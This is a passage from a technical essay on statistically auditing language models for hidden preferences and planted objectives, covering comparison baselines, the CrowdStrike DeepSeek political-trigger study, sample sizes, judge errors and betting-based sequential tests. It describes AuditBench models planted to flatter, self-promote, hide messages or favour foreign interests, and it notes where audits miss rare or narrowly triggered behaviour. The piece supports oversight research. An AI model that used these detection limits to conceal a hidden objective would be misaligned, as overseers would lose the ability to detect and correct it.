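In one of those five phrasings, the user asks whether there is "something faster than what we have", and Claude Code recommends Bun for its speed. A different set of questions might have given a very different rate. In the earlier study by Ong and Vikati, Claude Code recommended Bun in only 27 of 135 answers (20%) about package managers, a related category that includes Bun, and recommended its rival pnpm in 76. That study combined three Claude models, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but 20% and 63% are far enough apart that I would not describe Bun as a general preference of Claude Code without evidence from more kinds of request.

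The project affects an agent's choices at least as much as the wording does. In a project built with Next.js, a common framework for websites, both agents usually chose Vercel Cron for scheduled tasks (80% for Codex and 93% for Claude Code). In a Rails project, both usually limited traffic with a tool called Rack::Attack. Comparisons between agents should therefore use the same projects, because a different mix of projects could look like a difference in preference.

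Models from a single developer make a weaker baseline. The three Claude models had the same favourite tool in 18 of 20 categories once Ong and Vikati separated JavaScript from Python projects. The researchers expected this because they assume the models share most of their training data. If Anthropic had given all three the same preference, comparing them with each other would not reveal it.

With many models, it is possible to score how unusual each one is. For every answer $a$, Parikh computes

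$$s(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{count}(a)+1}{N+V},$$

where $\text{count}(a)$ is how often all the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of their answers and $V$ is the number of distinct answers in the category. A model's score is its average over all answers, and each extra point means that its answers are about half as likely among the other models. Scores ranged from 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Phi-4, a small open model.

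An unusual choice can be stable without being evidence of a hidden objective. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight runs, while most models said something else. GPT-5.6 Terra, from a different company, also said mango every time. When models depart from the most common answer, they tend to choose the same alternative. Of the condiment answers other than "ketchup", 91% were "mustard". Two models can therefore share an unusual preference without being otherwise connected.

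### The same model before a training step

A developer can often compare a model with an earlier version of itself. OpenAI did this when it found that "goblin" had become more common after the launch of GPT-5.1. If the requests and sampling settings are the same, a change in how often a word appears must come from something that happened between the two versions. The comparison will not reveal preferences that the earlier version already had, or identify which part of the training caused the change.

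Ordinary training also makes some choices more common. Parikh examined three openly published training pipelines and found that supervised fine-tuning was the largest step towards the answers that most models give, while later stages changed little. So if a model chooses a library 35% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% after, it helps to check whether other popular options rose similarly. A better control is a second copy of the model, trained the same way but without the suspected ingredient. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) includes such controls for five of its own model organisms, each trained on the same user requests as its counterpart but always with good answers.

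In a separate experiment, they used the plain before-and-after comparison to check 13 models from AuditBench, the collection of models with planted behaviours. The control was Qwen3-14B, the public model from which the 13 had been made. It had gone through its usual training but had none of the planted behaviours. The researchers preregistered two criteria, which means that they committed to them before running the check:

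- On requests designed to trigger the behaviour, the model had to show it more than 50% of the time.
- The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference from Qwen3-14B had to be above 20 percentage points.

Seven of the 13 models met both criteria. These included a model that invents citations about AI safety, one that is sceptical of AI laws, and one that defends the dignity of objects. The six that failed were each supposed to flatter users, defer to users' mistakes, write reward functions that an AI could exploit, hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data, promote themselves, or subtly favour Russian interests.

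Each criterion prevents a different mistake. If a planted flatterer praises weak work 70% of the time and the ordinary model does so 60% of the time (invented figures), most of the flatterer's praise is normal behaviour despite the high rate. The ten-point difference fails the second criterion. A model that promotes itself in 30% of answers when the control does so in 1% is clearly different, and would fail only because 30% is below the 50% threshold.

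Kane and colleagues wanted models with obvious behaviours on which to test another method, so strict criteria made sense. The same criteria would be a poor basis for declaring a model free of hidden objectives. Self-promotion and secret loyalty are close to what an auditor would most like to catch, and a model with such an aim may act on it only occasionally. The earlier chocolate example, a rise from 1% to 10%, would fail both criteria however many recipes one collected.

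Outsiders can make this comparison only if the developer has released the earlier version. The earlier version is often available for models built on public ones, like those in AuditBench, but outsiders studying Codex or Claude Code usually have to rely on the other baselines.

### Matched prompts that differ in one detail

The last baseline needs only one model. The auditor writes pairs of requests that are the same except for one detail and checks whether the answers differ. Kane and colleagues wrote pairs roughly like this for their AuditBench models. In one request, a hobbyist who trains a small model to recognise birds asks whether new rules on AI computing power will affect him. In the other, a hobbyist woodworker asks the same about rules on power tools. A model biased against regulation in general should be negative about the rules in both answers, while one biased only against AI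 regulation should be negative only in the first.

Comparing outputs from prompts that differ in one detail works well for preferences that depend on the situation. One AuditBench model gives only favourable feedback to Anthropic researchers and ordinary feedback to everyone else. Its average feedback might look normal, because few users are Anthropic researchers, but submitting the same proposal once as an Anthropic researcher and once as someone else would reveal the preference. The method can't detect a preference that applies everywhere. A model that puts chocolate in every recipe will do so whether a student or a company asks, so the comparison will show no difference. The auditor also has to guess which detail to change.

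CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) applies the method to a model that people already use. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, wrote 50 programming tasks and gave them to DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China. It added short descriptions of the customer to the instructions, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions of these instructions, producing 30,250 responses per model. A language model then judged how secure each program was.

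Without any such description, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% were. That is an increase of 8.2 percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike calls it almost 50%. Each version of the instructions had 250 responses, so 68 programs were vulnerable, compared with about 48 expected at the 19% rate. CrowdStrike also reports significant increases for mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

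A customer's location should not affect how a program stores passwords, so a real difference here is hard to defend as a reasonable choice. It is less certain how much of the difference comes from Tibet, because the baseline mentions neither Tibet nor an industrial control system. A rate for the same kind of system in another country would help separate the two effects, but CrowdStrike's report does not include one. With 121 versions, about six would also pass the usual 5% significance test by chance alone, and the report does not describe how the analysis allowed for this.

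CrowdStrike checked its automated judge against a human on 85 responses and found it 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code, but did not report its accuracy separately for programs with political references. If the judge could see those references, they may have affected its scores. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. If it refused some tasks more than others, the programs it did write are not a fair match for the baseline.

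CrowdStrike compared models as well as matched prompts, and found that Western models almost always wrote the code for Falun Gong. The problem was therefore probably something about DeepSeek-R1 rather than the request itself. The company doubts that anyone deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It thinks that training to follow Chinese political rules may have given certain names negative associations, which then affected unrelated work. The prompts alone can't confirm this, because a deliberate instruction and an accidental association could produce the same difference.

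## How many samples a specific suspicion needs

An auditor who suspects one particular feature, and has a model to compare with, can test the suspicion mostly by counting. Suppose the auditor suspects that a new model puts chocolate in recipes more often than an older one. The auditor asks each model for the same number of recipes and counts the ones with chocolate. The two counts will usually differ a little even if both models are equally likely to include chocolate, so the auditor also needs a rule for how big a difference to take seriously.

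The *null hypothesis* is the claim that a test may reject, here that both models use chocolate at the same rate. The *false positive rate* is how often the test reports a difference when there is none. The auditor sets it in advance, usually at 5%. *Power* is the probability that the test detects a difference of a given size, and it rises with the number of samples. A common target is 80%, at which the test misses one in five real differences of that size. The test below is two-sided, so it can report a difference whether the new model uses more chocolate or less.

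### From two rates to a sample size

Let $p_1$ be the older model's true rate, $p_2$ the new model's, $d=p_2-p_1$ the difference, and $n$ the number of recipes from each model. If the null hypothesis is true and both rates equal $\bar p$, the gap between the two observed rates varies around zero with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_0=\sqrt{\frac{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}}.$$

In large samples the gap follows a bell curve, which has 5% of its area more than 1.96 standard deviations from the centre. The test therefore reports a difference when the gap is larger than $1.96\,\sigma_0$ in either direction.

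If the rates do differ, the gap varies around $d$ instead, with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_1=\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A bell curve has 80% of its area above the point 0.842 standard deviations below its centre. To get 80% power, the auditor needs the cut-off to fall at that point, so that $d = 1.96\,\sigma_0+0.842\,\sigma_1$. Taking $\bar p$ as the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$ and solving for $n$ gives

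$$n=\frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{d^2}.$$

The top of the fraction is how much single recipes vary by chance, scaled up for the chosen error rates, and the bottom is the square of the difference.

Suppose (all the figures in this example are invented) that the older model uses chocolate in 5% of recipes and the new one in 15%. The formula gives 141 recipes from each model. The auditor should then expect about 7 with chocolate from the older model and 21 from the new one, and the test reports a difference when the counts are about ten apart. Smaller differences take many more recipes:

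| Older model | New model | Recipes from each model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 141 |
| 5% | 10% | 435 |
| 5% | 7% | about 2,210 |
| 5% | 6% | about 8,160 |

The sample size depends on the inverse square of the difference, so a difference one tenth as large would take 100 times as many recipes if chance variation stayed the same. The table shows a factor of 58 because a feature that appears in 5% or 6% of recipes varies less from sample to sample than one that appears in 15%.

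Making the test stricter adds far fewer samples. An auditor who tests many features at once may have to lower the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1%, which raises the 141 recipes to 306. Raising the power from 80% to 95% instead requires 231. The auditor can also save samples by reusing old ones. If a large stored collection already shows that the older model's rate is almost exactly 5%, about 3,930 recipes from the new model are enough to detect a rate of 6%.

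The formula relies on the bell curve, which fits badly when a model produces only a handful of recipes with the feature. If the expected count is below about five, calculating the probabilities exactly is safer.

Even a one-point shift, from 5% to 6%, puts chocolate in 100,000 more recipes if people ask the new model for ten million. An audit with 300 recipes from each model would report this shift only about 8% of the time, barely more often than the 5% of the time it would report a difference between two identical models. If such an audit finds no difference, that is therefore almost no evidence against a shift of this size.

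Generating 8,160 recipes from each of two models doesn't cost much. But the auditor may need far more than that, because the formula assumes that every request is for a recipe, that the answers are independent of each other, and that nobody mislabels them.

### Requests that do not call for a recipe

If one in fifty ordinary requests asks for a recipe, the auditor needs to send each model about 7,000 requests to collect 141 recipes. Detecting the one-point shift would take about 408,000 requests per model.

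An auditor who can write the requests can ask only for recipes, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, so every sample is relevant. How often the preference appears then depends on which recipes the auditor asks for. A model might add chocolate to many desserts and no soups, so a set of requests with too many soups would hide the preference. An auditor who works from logs of past conversations gets the right mixture of recipes but has to search through all the other requests to find them.

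The auditor should also leave those other requests out of the rates. Suppose both models recommend a film in 5% of answers of every kind, except that the new model does so in 15% of its recipes. If the auditor compares only the recipes, the rates are 5% and 15%, and about 7,000 requests per model are enough. Including all the answers narrows the difference to 5% against 5.2%, for which the formula gives about 190,000 requests per model.

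### Repeated answers to the same prompt

It is easy to collect 2,000 recipes by writing 100 prompts and asking each one 20 times. Those recipes are worth much less than 2,000 recipes from different prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. Let $N$ be the total number of answers, $m$ the number per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. The number of independent answers that would give the same precision is

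$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 recipes give as much information as $2000/(1+19\cdot 0.5)$, or about 190, independent recipes. A correlation this high is plausible for models that repeat themselves. If 5% of all recipes have chocolate, it means that when one answer to a prompt has chocolate, another answer to the same prompt has it about 53% of the time.

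Repeating the prompts more times soon stops helping. As $m$ grows, each prompt becomes equivalent to at most $1/\rho$ independent answers, so with this correlation 100 prompts can never be equivalent to more than 200 independent answers, however often the auditor repeats them. If prompts are easy to write, it is better to write 2,000 and ask each one once.

CrowdStrike's 250 programs for each version of its instructions came from only 50 tasks. Its report does not give the correlation between programs written for the same task, but if it were 0.5, the 250 programs would provide about as much information as 83 independent ones. By the formula, an auditor needs 414 independent programs per version to have 80% power to detect the reported difference between 19% and 27.2%. CrowdStrike's comparison is somewhat stronger than these figures suggest because it used the same tasks in every version.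 A task that often leads to insecure code in one version probably does so in the other, and comparing the versions task by task removes that shared variation.

### Mistakes by the judge

Few auditors would read thousands of recipes, so a language model usually decides which ones have the feature. Let $s$ be the proportion of chocolate recipes that this judge catches and $f$ the proportion of other recipes that it wrongly marks as having chocolate. A true rate of $p$ then appears as

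$$q=sp+f(1-p),$$

and the apparent difference between two models is $(s-f)(p_2-p_1)$. If the judge catches 90% of chocolate recipes and wrongly marks 5% of the rest, true rates of 5% and 15% appear as 9.25% and 17.75%. The difference shrinks from 10 points to 8.5, the chance variation grows, and the auditor needs 253 recipes from each model instead of 141.

This calculation assumes the easier case, in which the judge has the same error rates on both models. Suppose both models use chocolate in 5% of recipes, but the new one often describes crusts as "chocolate-brown", so the judge wrongly marks 8% of its other recipes as using chocolate, compared with 5% for the other model. The models will then appear to differ by almost three percentage points, and collecting more samples will tend to make this false difference more statistically significant. The auditor can find the problem by having people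 check a random selection of the judge's labels, separately for each model.

### When the feature never appears

Sometimes the count is zero. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of finding no chocolate in $n$ independent recipes is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that remains reasonably compatible with a count of zero is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

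Under the rule of three, if something never appears in n samples, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. An auditor who finds no chocolate in 300 recipes can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of chocolate recipes is below about 1%. Lowering this limit to one in ten thousand takes 30,000 recipes without chocolate.

The $n$ in the rule is the number of independent recipes. Three hundred ordinary requests might include only six recipes, and six recipes without chocolate are compatible with any rate up to 39%. (The approximation $3/n$ is poor for such a small number, so this figure comes from the exact equation.)

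In Ong's comparison, Claude Code recommended OpenAI's Statsig in none of 75 answers, so the rule of three puts the upper limit on its recommendation rate at 4%. But those answers came from 25 combinations of phrasing and project, each run three times. If the three runs always agreed, the repeats would add no information, so the effective sample size would be 25 and the limit about 12%.

### Checking the results as they arrive

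To use the sample-size formula, the auditor has to guess the size of the difference before collecting any data. If the true difference is larger than the guess, many of the samples were unnecessary. If it is smaller, the audit will probably miss it.

Testing after each batch of recipes and stopping as soon as a test shows a difference increases the chance of a false positive. With five evenly spaced tests, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14% instead of 5%. An auditor who keeps testing forever is certain to get one eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*. They use a different kind of test, based on betting, that lets the auditor stop at any time. In their experiments on finding cases that AI systems handle badly, 20 observations were sometimes enough for such a test to be conclusive.

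Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025, apply betting to the comparison of two language models. The idea is to bet imaginary money that the models differ. If they don't, no way of betting makes money on average, so a large profit is evidence that they do. The bettor starts with a wealth of $W_0=1$, and the test then repeats these steps:

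1. Send the same prompt to the older and the new model, and give each answer a score between 0 and 1. Call the older model's score $b_t$ and the new model's $b'_t$. For recipes, the score could be 1 with chocolate and 0 without.
2. Convert both scores with a function $\phi$, a small neural network whose values stay between $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$. Its training on earlier prompts pushes it towards higher values for scores that are typical of the older model.
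3. Multiply the wealth by $S_t=1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)$, so that $W_t=W_{t-1}S_t$.
4. If $W_t$ has reached $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen false positive rate, stop and report a difference. For a rate of 5%, this means stopping at a wealth of 20.
5. Otherwise, train the network on the new scores as well and go on to the next prompt.

The network must place its bet before it trains on the scores that decide the bet, because otherwise it could win by using chance patterns it had already learned from those scores.

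For example, suppose a fixed function replaces the network and gives 0.25 to a recipe without chocolate and $-0.25$ to one with it. The wealth is then multiplied by 1.5 when only the new model uses chocolate, halves when only the older model does, and otherwise stays the same. Eight increases without a decrease are enough for it to pass 20.

If the two models choose independently at the invented rates of 5% and 15%, the bettor wins on 14.25% of prompts and loses on 4.25%. The wealth then grows by about 2.9% per prompt and typically passes 20 after about 106 prompts. If the rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely and the average factor is exactly 1. In most runs the wealth still shrinks, because a win and a loss together leave three quarters of it.

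When the models are the same, a lucky run of wins can still raise the bettor's wealth from 1 to 20, but this happens in at most one audit in twenty. If it happened more often, a bettor who always stopped at 20 would end up with more than 1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. This bound, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole audit, so the auditor can check the wealth after every prompt.

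The saving in samples is smaller than a comparison of 106 with 141 might suggest, because in a real test the best bet has to be learned along the way, and some runs take much longer than the typical one. Small differences also still require many samples. Telling a 5% rate from a 6% rate would take about 6,200 prompts even if the best bet were known in advance. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which studies sequential tests of whether a model update does harm, finds that the number of labels needed also follows an inverse-square law. The informative prompts are those on which the two versions disagree, just as only disagreements change the wealth in the recipe game.

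Rare triggers again increase the number of prompts needed. If only one prompt in fifty asks for a recipe, the other 49 leave the wealth unchanged, so the test needs about 5,300 prompts instead of 106. Richter and colleagues say their test is not designed for very isolated changes, such as a backdoor that ordinary prompts don't trigger.

### Tolerating small changes

Almost every update changes a model a little, and an auditor may not want an alarm each time. Richter and colleagues therefore add a tolerance, $\epsilon$. They define the distance between two models as the largest average value of $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ that any network of the permitted kind can achieve. The null hypothesis becomes that this distance is at most $\epsilon$, and the wealth now changes by

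$$S_t=\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}.$$

If the distance is within the tolerance, the numerator averages at most $1+\epsilon$. That is never more than $e^\epsilon$, so the bettor still can't expect a profit and the limit on false positives holds.

The division makes real differences harder to detect. In the recipe example, the distance is just under the difference in rates, so a ten-point difference gives a distance of about 0.1. With $\epsilon=0.02$, the fixed bet needs about 360 prompts instead of 106. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the wealth shrinks by about 2% per prompt even with the best possible bet, so the test will probably never detect the difference, although it is about twice the tolerance. Richter and colleagues prove that the test eventually detects differences above the tolerance only if the network's bets gain quickly enough, which no network's bets can do in this example.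 Setting a tolerance of five points therefore doesn't guarantee that the test will catch every difference above five points.

Choosing a tolerance is also hard. In one experiment, Richter and colleagues compared translations by Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, with those by Aya-23-8B, a model trained for many languages. They set the tolerance to the distance produced by a harmless change, adding a few worked examples to Llama's prompt. The test detected a difference in nearly all of 32 runs after only 100 samples.

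They repeated this with larger versions of both models and found nothing in ten runs of up to 600 samples. The worked examples improved the larger Llama's translations almost as much as switching to the larger Aya did, so the tolerance was much higher. The two models were similar enough by that standard, even though their average translation scores were 0.079 and 0.123.

### How well the test detected altered models

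The main experiments used Llama 3 8B Instruct, Gemma 1.1 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2. Richter and colleagues trained each model on unsafe answers to undo its safety training, and saved ten versions along the way. They tested the original and altered models on a set of prompts meant to draw out toxic language, and an automated classifier scored the answers for toxicity.

They ran the test without a tolerance 48 times on each altered version, with up to 2,000 samples per run. The test detected the change in almost 80% of runs even for the altered versions of Llama closest to the original. Versions further from the original needed fewer samples, and according to the paper, detection usually takes hundreds of prompts. That fits the formula, since undoing a model's safety training is a fairly large change.

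The false-positive test compared each original model with itself, using different random seeds. The rate stayed below 5% for all three models, but there were only 24 runs per model. By the rule of three, even zero false positives in 24 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 12%, so the mathematical guarantee is much better evidence than the experiment.

Two other results were above 5%. One altered version of Llama, compared with itself, produced false positives in 8% of runs, which is two out of 24, while the other nine versions produced none. In a test with a tolerance, one model produced three false positives in 24 runs at two of the settings. A test with a true rate of 5% would produce three or more about 12% of the time, so this is not much of a reason to doubt the guarantee. (The paper gives 8.6%, which is the probability of exactly three.)

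Richter and colleagues also measured how often an ordinary test gives false positives when someone repeats it on a growing sample. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard check of whether two sets of scores come from the same distribution. For two of the three models, it gave false positives in 8.3% of runs (two runs for each model). The betting test gave false positives in 4.2% of runs (one run) for one of those models and in none for the other. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, but the experiment is too small to show how large it is.

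They also added random noise to the toxicity scores. The test needed more samples, but its detection rates eventually settled at the same level as before. This result doesn't cover errors that depend on the model. Richter and colleagues warn that a rough substitute for the right score may respond to changes in some unrelated behaviour.

The test can detect unintended side effects of training. Training Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity produced five models that were all more toxic on average, and at low tolerances the test detected all five in every run. The most toxic model, which had been trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version of Llama deliberately trained to refuse less.

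### Later applications

All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and far stronger ones have since replaced them. The limit on false positives doesn't depend on which models an auditor compares, but the detection rates do, so the 80% may not hold for current models.

Betting tests are now used on paid services. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a system that regularly sends 800 short requests to a company's hosted model and compares the answers with an earlier batch. It accumulates evidence across batches much as a betting test accumulates wealth. In trials on models they hosted themselves, the system detected a different model, a new version, new serving software or lower numerical precision in the next batch. It needed 18 batches, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in the temperature setting from 0.7 to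 0.6.

In December 2025 the system reported a change in a model hosted by Parasail. The company confirmed that it had moved the model to different hardware after a machine failed. A statistically solid change in a model's outputs can therefore have a mundane cause, such as a hardware failure.

Another line of work reduces the number of answers people must label. In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) test whether an update has improved a model, made it worse or changed it by less than a tolerance. They set the outcome $Y$ to 1 when the new version gets a prompt right and the old one gets it wrong, to $-1$ in the reverse case, and to 0 when both are right or both are wrong. One could define $Y$ the same way for chocolate.

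A judge first predicts the outcome for every prompt. People then label prompts one at a time, and each label gives an estimate of the average outcome,

$$Z=\mu+\frac{Y-m(X)}{r(X)},$$

where $m(X)$ is the judge's prediction for the prompt, $\mu$ is its average prediction over all prompts, and $r(X)$ is how likely people are to label this prompt compared with choosing at random. The fraction corrects the judge's error. Dividing by $r(X)$ makes up for choosing some prompts more often than others, so the estimates are right on average even if the judge isn't. The test bets on these estimates.

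People need to label far fewer prompts when the judge is more accurate. In one set of simulations with 3,000 prompts, the true change was seven percentage points and the tolerance was five. People had to label 1,535 prompts on average when the judge was 84.1% accurate, and 518 when it was 99.9% accurate.

Having people label mainly the prompts on which the judge is unsure can be inefficient, even when the judge is very accurate. In the same simulations, a common rule of this kind needed 1,426 labels with a 93.3% accurate judge and 2,743 with a 99.9% accurate one. The rule rarely selects prompts on which the judge is confident, so $r(X)$ is tiny for them. If one of these is selected and the judge is wrong about it, dividing by $r(X)$ makes the correction enormous. The test has to keep its bets small in case that happens, so the wealth grows slowly even if it never does. Zhou, Xie and Liu instead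 propose labelling a prompt more often the more the judge's prediction might overstate the evidence for the conclusion under test.

They also tried the method on real answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. Labelling random prompts without a judge took 5.4 times as many labels. They again compared old models, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, and correctness on an exam is easier to judge than most free choices.

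All of these comparisons need answers from both versions, but an auditor may not be able to query the old one after the developer withdraws it. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, instead compare a stream of new outputs with a stored set from before any change. Their limit on false alarms is approximate and becomes more accurate as the stored set grows, but they report that 30 stored outputs were enough in practice. Thirty is probably too few for a rare feature. If the old model used chocolate in 5% of its recipes, a stored set of 30 would contain no chocolate recipes about a fifth of the time, and every later chocolate recipe would then look like evidence of a change.

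## Testing for a difference of unknown kind

So far the auditor has known what to count, but often the auditor has only two sets of outputs, one from an older model and one from a new one, and doesn't know how they might differ. The auditor can either list many features and test each one, or test, without naming any feature, whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution.

### Many features at once

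Suppose the auditor lists 1,000 features of recipes, such as chocolate, garlic and the number of steps, and tests each with a false positive rate of 5%. Two identical models will appear to differ in about 50 features. Even with 20 independent features, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

The *p-value* of a comparison is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. An ordinary test reports a difference when the p-value is below 0.05. The simplest way to limit false reports when testing many features is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides this cut-off by the number of features. With 1,000 features, the cut-off becomes 0.00005. The chance of at least one false report is then at most the sum of the 1,000 separate chances, which is 5%. This holds even when features overlap, as chocolate and cocoa do.

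In the example with true chocolate rates of 5% and 15%, replacing 1.96 with the stricter cut-off of 4.06 in the sample-size formula raises the required sample from 141 to about 430 recipes from each model. The same 430 recipes can be used to test all 1,000 features. With only 141 recipes, the stricter cut-off would reduce the chance of detecting the difference in chocolate rates from 80% to about 10%.

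Testing a longer list of features takes relatively few extra recipes. A list of 50,000 features, enough to test every common English word separately, takes about 590 recipes from each model, and a million features take about 710. An auditor could find the chocolate preference without suspecting it beforehand, by counting every word. Small differences still take many recipes to detect, about 24,900 to tell 5% from 6% with 1,000 features. Counting words also won't reveal some preferences, such as a slightly warmer tone towards certain customers.

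CrowdStrike's comparison of 121 versions of its instructions shows how much the correction can matter. Even if the baseline were exact and the programs independent, the increase in vulnerable code for the Tibetan customer would have a p-value of about 0.001. This is above the Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0004 for 121 comparisons, although comparing the versions task by task might give a smaller p-value.

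Bonferroni guards against even a single false report. An auditor who plans to check every reported feature anyway may accept a few, as long as most of the reports are right. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false reports among all reports. The usual way to keep it below a limit $q$ is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which has three steps for $m$ features:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest, $p_{(1)},\dots,p_{(m)}$.
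2. Find the largest $i$ for which $p_{(i)}\le iq/m$.
3. Report the $i$ features with the smallest p-values.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 features have p-values of at most 0.002. Chance alone would produce about two that small, so roughly 5% of the 40 are probably false positives.

How many recipes this saves depends on how many habits the model has. The model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained has dozens. If 50 of the 1,000 features really rose from 5% to 15%, about 275 recipes from each model would be enough to find 80% of those features. For a model with a single habit, this saves almost no recipes, because the smallest p-value still has to meet the Bonferroni cut-off, $q/m$.

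The procedure's guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. But some recipe features substitute for each other, as butter and oil do. A stricter version that allows for every kind of dependence divides $q$ by about 7.5 when there are 1,000 features.

### Whether the distributions differ at all

Testing features separately works badly when a difference consists of many tiny changes. A test of the whole distribution can add them up. Suppose the auditor sorts each recipe into one of $k$ categories, for instance by dish, and let $p_i$ and $q_i$ be the two models' probabilities for category $i$. The *total variation distance* between the models is

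$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k}|p_i-q_i|.$$

The total variation distance between two models is the largest gap between them in the probability of any set of categories. If the only categories are "chocolate" and "no chocolate", and 5% of one model's recipes contain chocolate while 15% of the other's do, the distance is 0.1. At that distance, someone who sees one recipe and guesses which model wrote it can be right at most 55% of the time.

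Theorems give the sample size needed to detect any distance of at least $v$ as a function of $k$ and $v$, up to a constant factor. The figures below are for $v=0.1$ and omit the constants.

| Task | Order | 1,000 categories | 1,000,000 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare a model with a known distribution | $\sqrt{k}/v^2$ | 3,160 | 100,000 |
| Compare two unknown distributions | $\max\{k^{2/3}/v^{4/3},\,\sqrt{k}/v^2\}$ | 3,160 | 215,000 |
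| Learn one distribution to within $v$ | $k/v^2$ | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |

The original result for a known distribution comes from Paninski, in *A coincidence-based test for uniformity given very sparsely-sampled discrete data*, who proved it for equally likely categories. The same order holds for any known distribution, as Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, note. For two unknown distributions, the theorem is due to Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*. They also give the order for learning, which *Efficient average-case population recovery in the presence of insertions and deletions* (2019) calls a folklore result. (Several of these papers leave out the factor ½ in the distance, which changes only the constants.)

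These orders are for tests that may fail as often as one time in three. The required sample size grows fairly slowly as the allowed failure probability falls. According to a formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), lowering that probability from a third to one in a thousand multiplies the largest term in the sample size by about 2.5 for 1,000 categories.

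Testing takes far fewer samples than learning because the auditor doesn't need to estimate the probability of any category. Paninski's test counts coincidences, which are samples that fall into the same category, like shared birthdays in the birthday problem. Coincidences are least common when all categories are equally likely, so too many of them are evidence that some categories are more likely than others.

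With 3,160 samples and 1,000 equally likely categories, for example, one expects about 4,990 matching pairs. If half of the categories are 20% more likely and half are 20% less likely, the distance is 0.1 and the expected number rises to about 5,190. The extra 200 pairs are about 2.8 standard deviations, which is enough for a fairly reliable test. But each category has only about three samples, far too few to detect a 20% change.

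For two unknown distributions, Chan and colleagues draw about the same number of samples from each model and compute

$$Z=\sum_{i}\left(\frac{(a_i-b_i)^2}{a_i+b_i}-1\right),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two models' counts for category $i$, and the sum leaves out categories with no recipes. If both models are equally likely to produce the category, each of its recipes is like a fair coin flip between them. The squared gap between heads and tails in $j$ flips averages $j$, so the fraction averages 1, and subtracting 1 makes the average contribution zero. Counts of 7 and 21 contribute 6, while 14 and 14 contribute $-1$. The test reports a difference when $Z$ exceeds a cut-off that grows with the square root of the sample size.

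Whether this works better than testing each category depends on where the difference lies. The next table shows roughly how many recipes are needed from each model for an 80% chance of reporting some difference. Both rows are for 1,000 categories and a distance of 0.1.

| Difference | Each category, with Bonferroni | Whole distribution, with $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| One category rises from 5% to 15% | 430 | 1,500 |
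| Half the categories become 20% more likely, half 20% less | 60,000 | 6,000 |

A model with one conspicuous habit resembles the first row, so separate tests should detect it sooner. A diffuse preference, such as the reward models' bias toward certain writing styles, is probably closer to the second row.

All of this requires categories, which the auditor has to choose because there are far too many possible texts to treat each one as its own category. Llama 3 builds its answers from a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so about $10^{255}$ different answers of 50 tokens are possible. Even the square root of that number is about $10^{128}$. Most of these texts are gibberish that no model would write, but two recipes of ordinary length will still almost never match word for word. If no text occurs twice, every term of $Z$ is $1/1-1$, or zero, so $Z$ is zero even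 if one model puts chocolate in every recipe.

Coarser categories produce coincidences again, but they can hide the difference. For example, an auditor who sorts recipes by dish puts a chocolate omelette and a cheese omelette in the same category.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares features of the texts, so it doesn't need two texts to be identical. Let $\phi(y)$ be a list of numbers that describes the answer $y$. The MMD is the squared distance between the two models' average lists. With $\kappa(y,y')=\phi(y)\cdot\phi(y')$ as a measure of how similar two answers are, it can also be written as

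$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(y_P,y_P')+\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(y_Q,y_Q')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,\kappa(y_P,y_Q),$$

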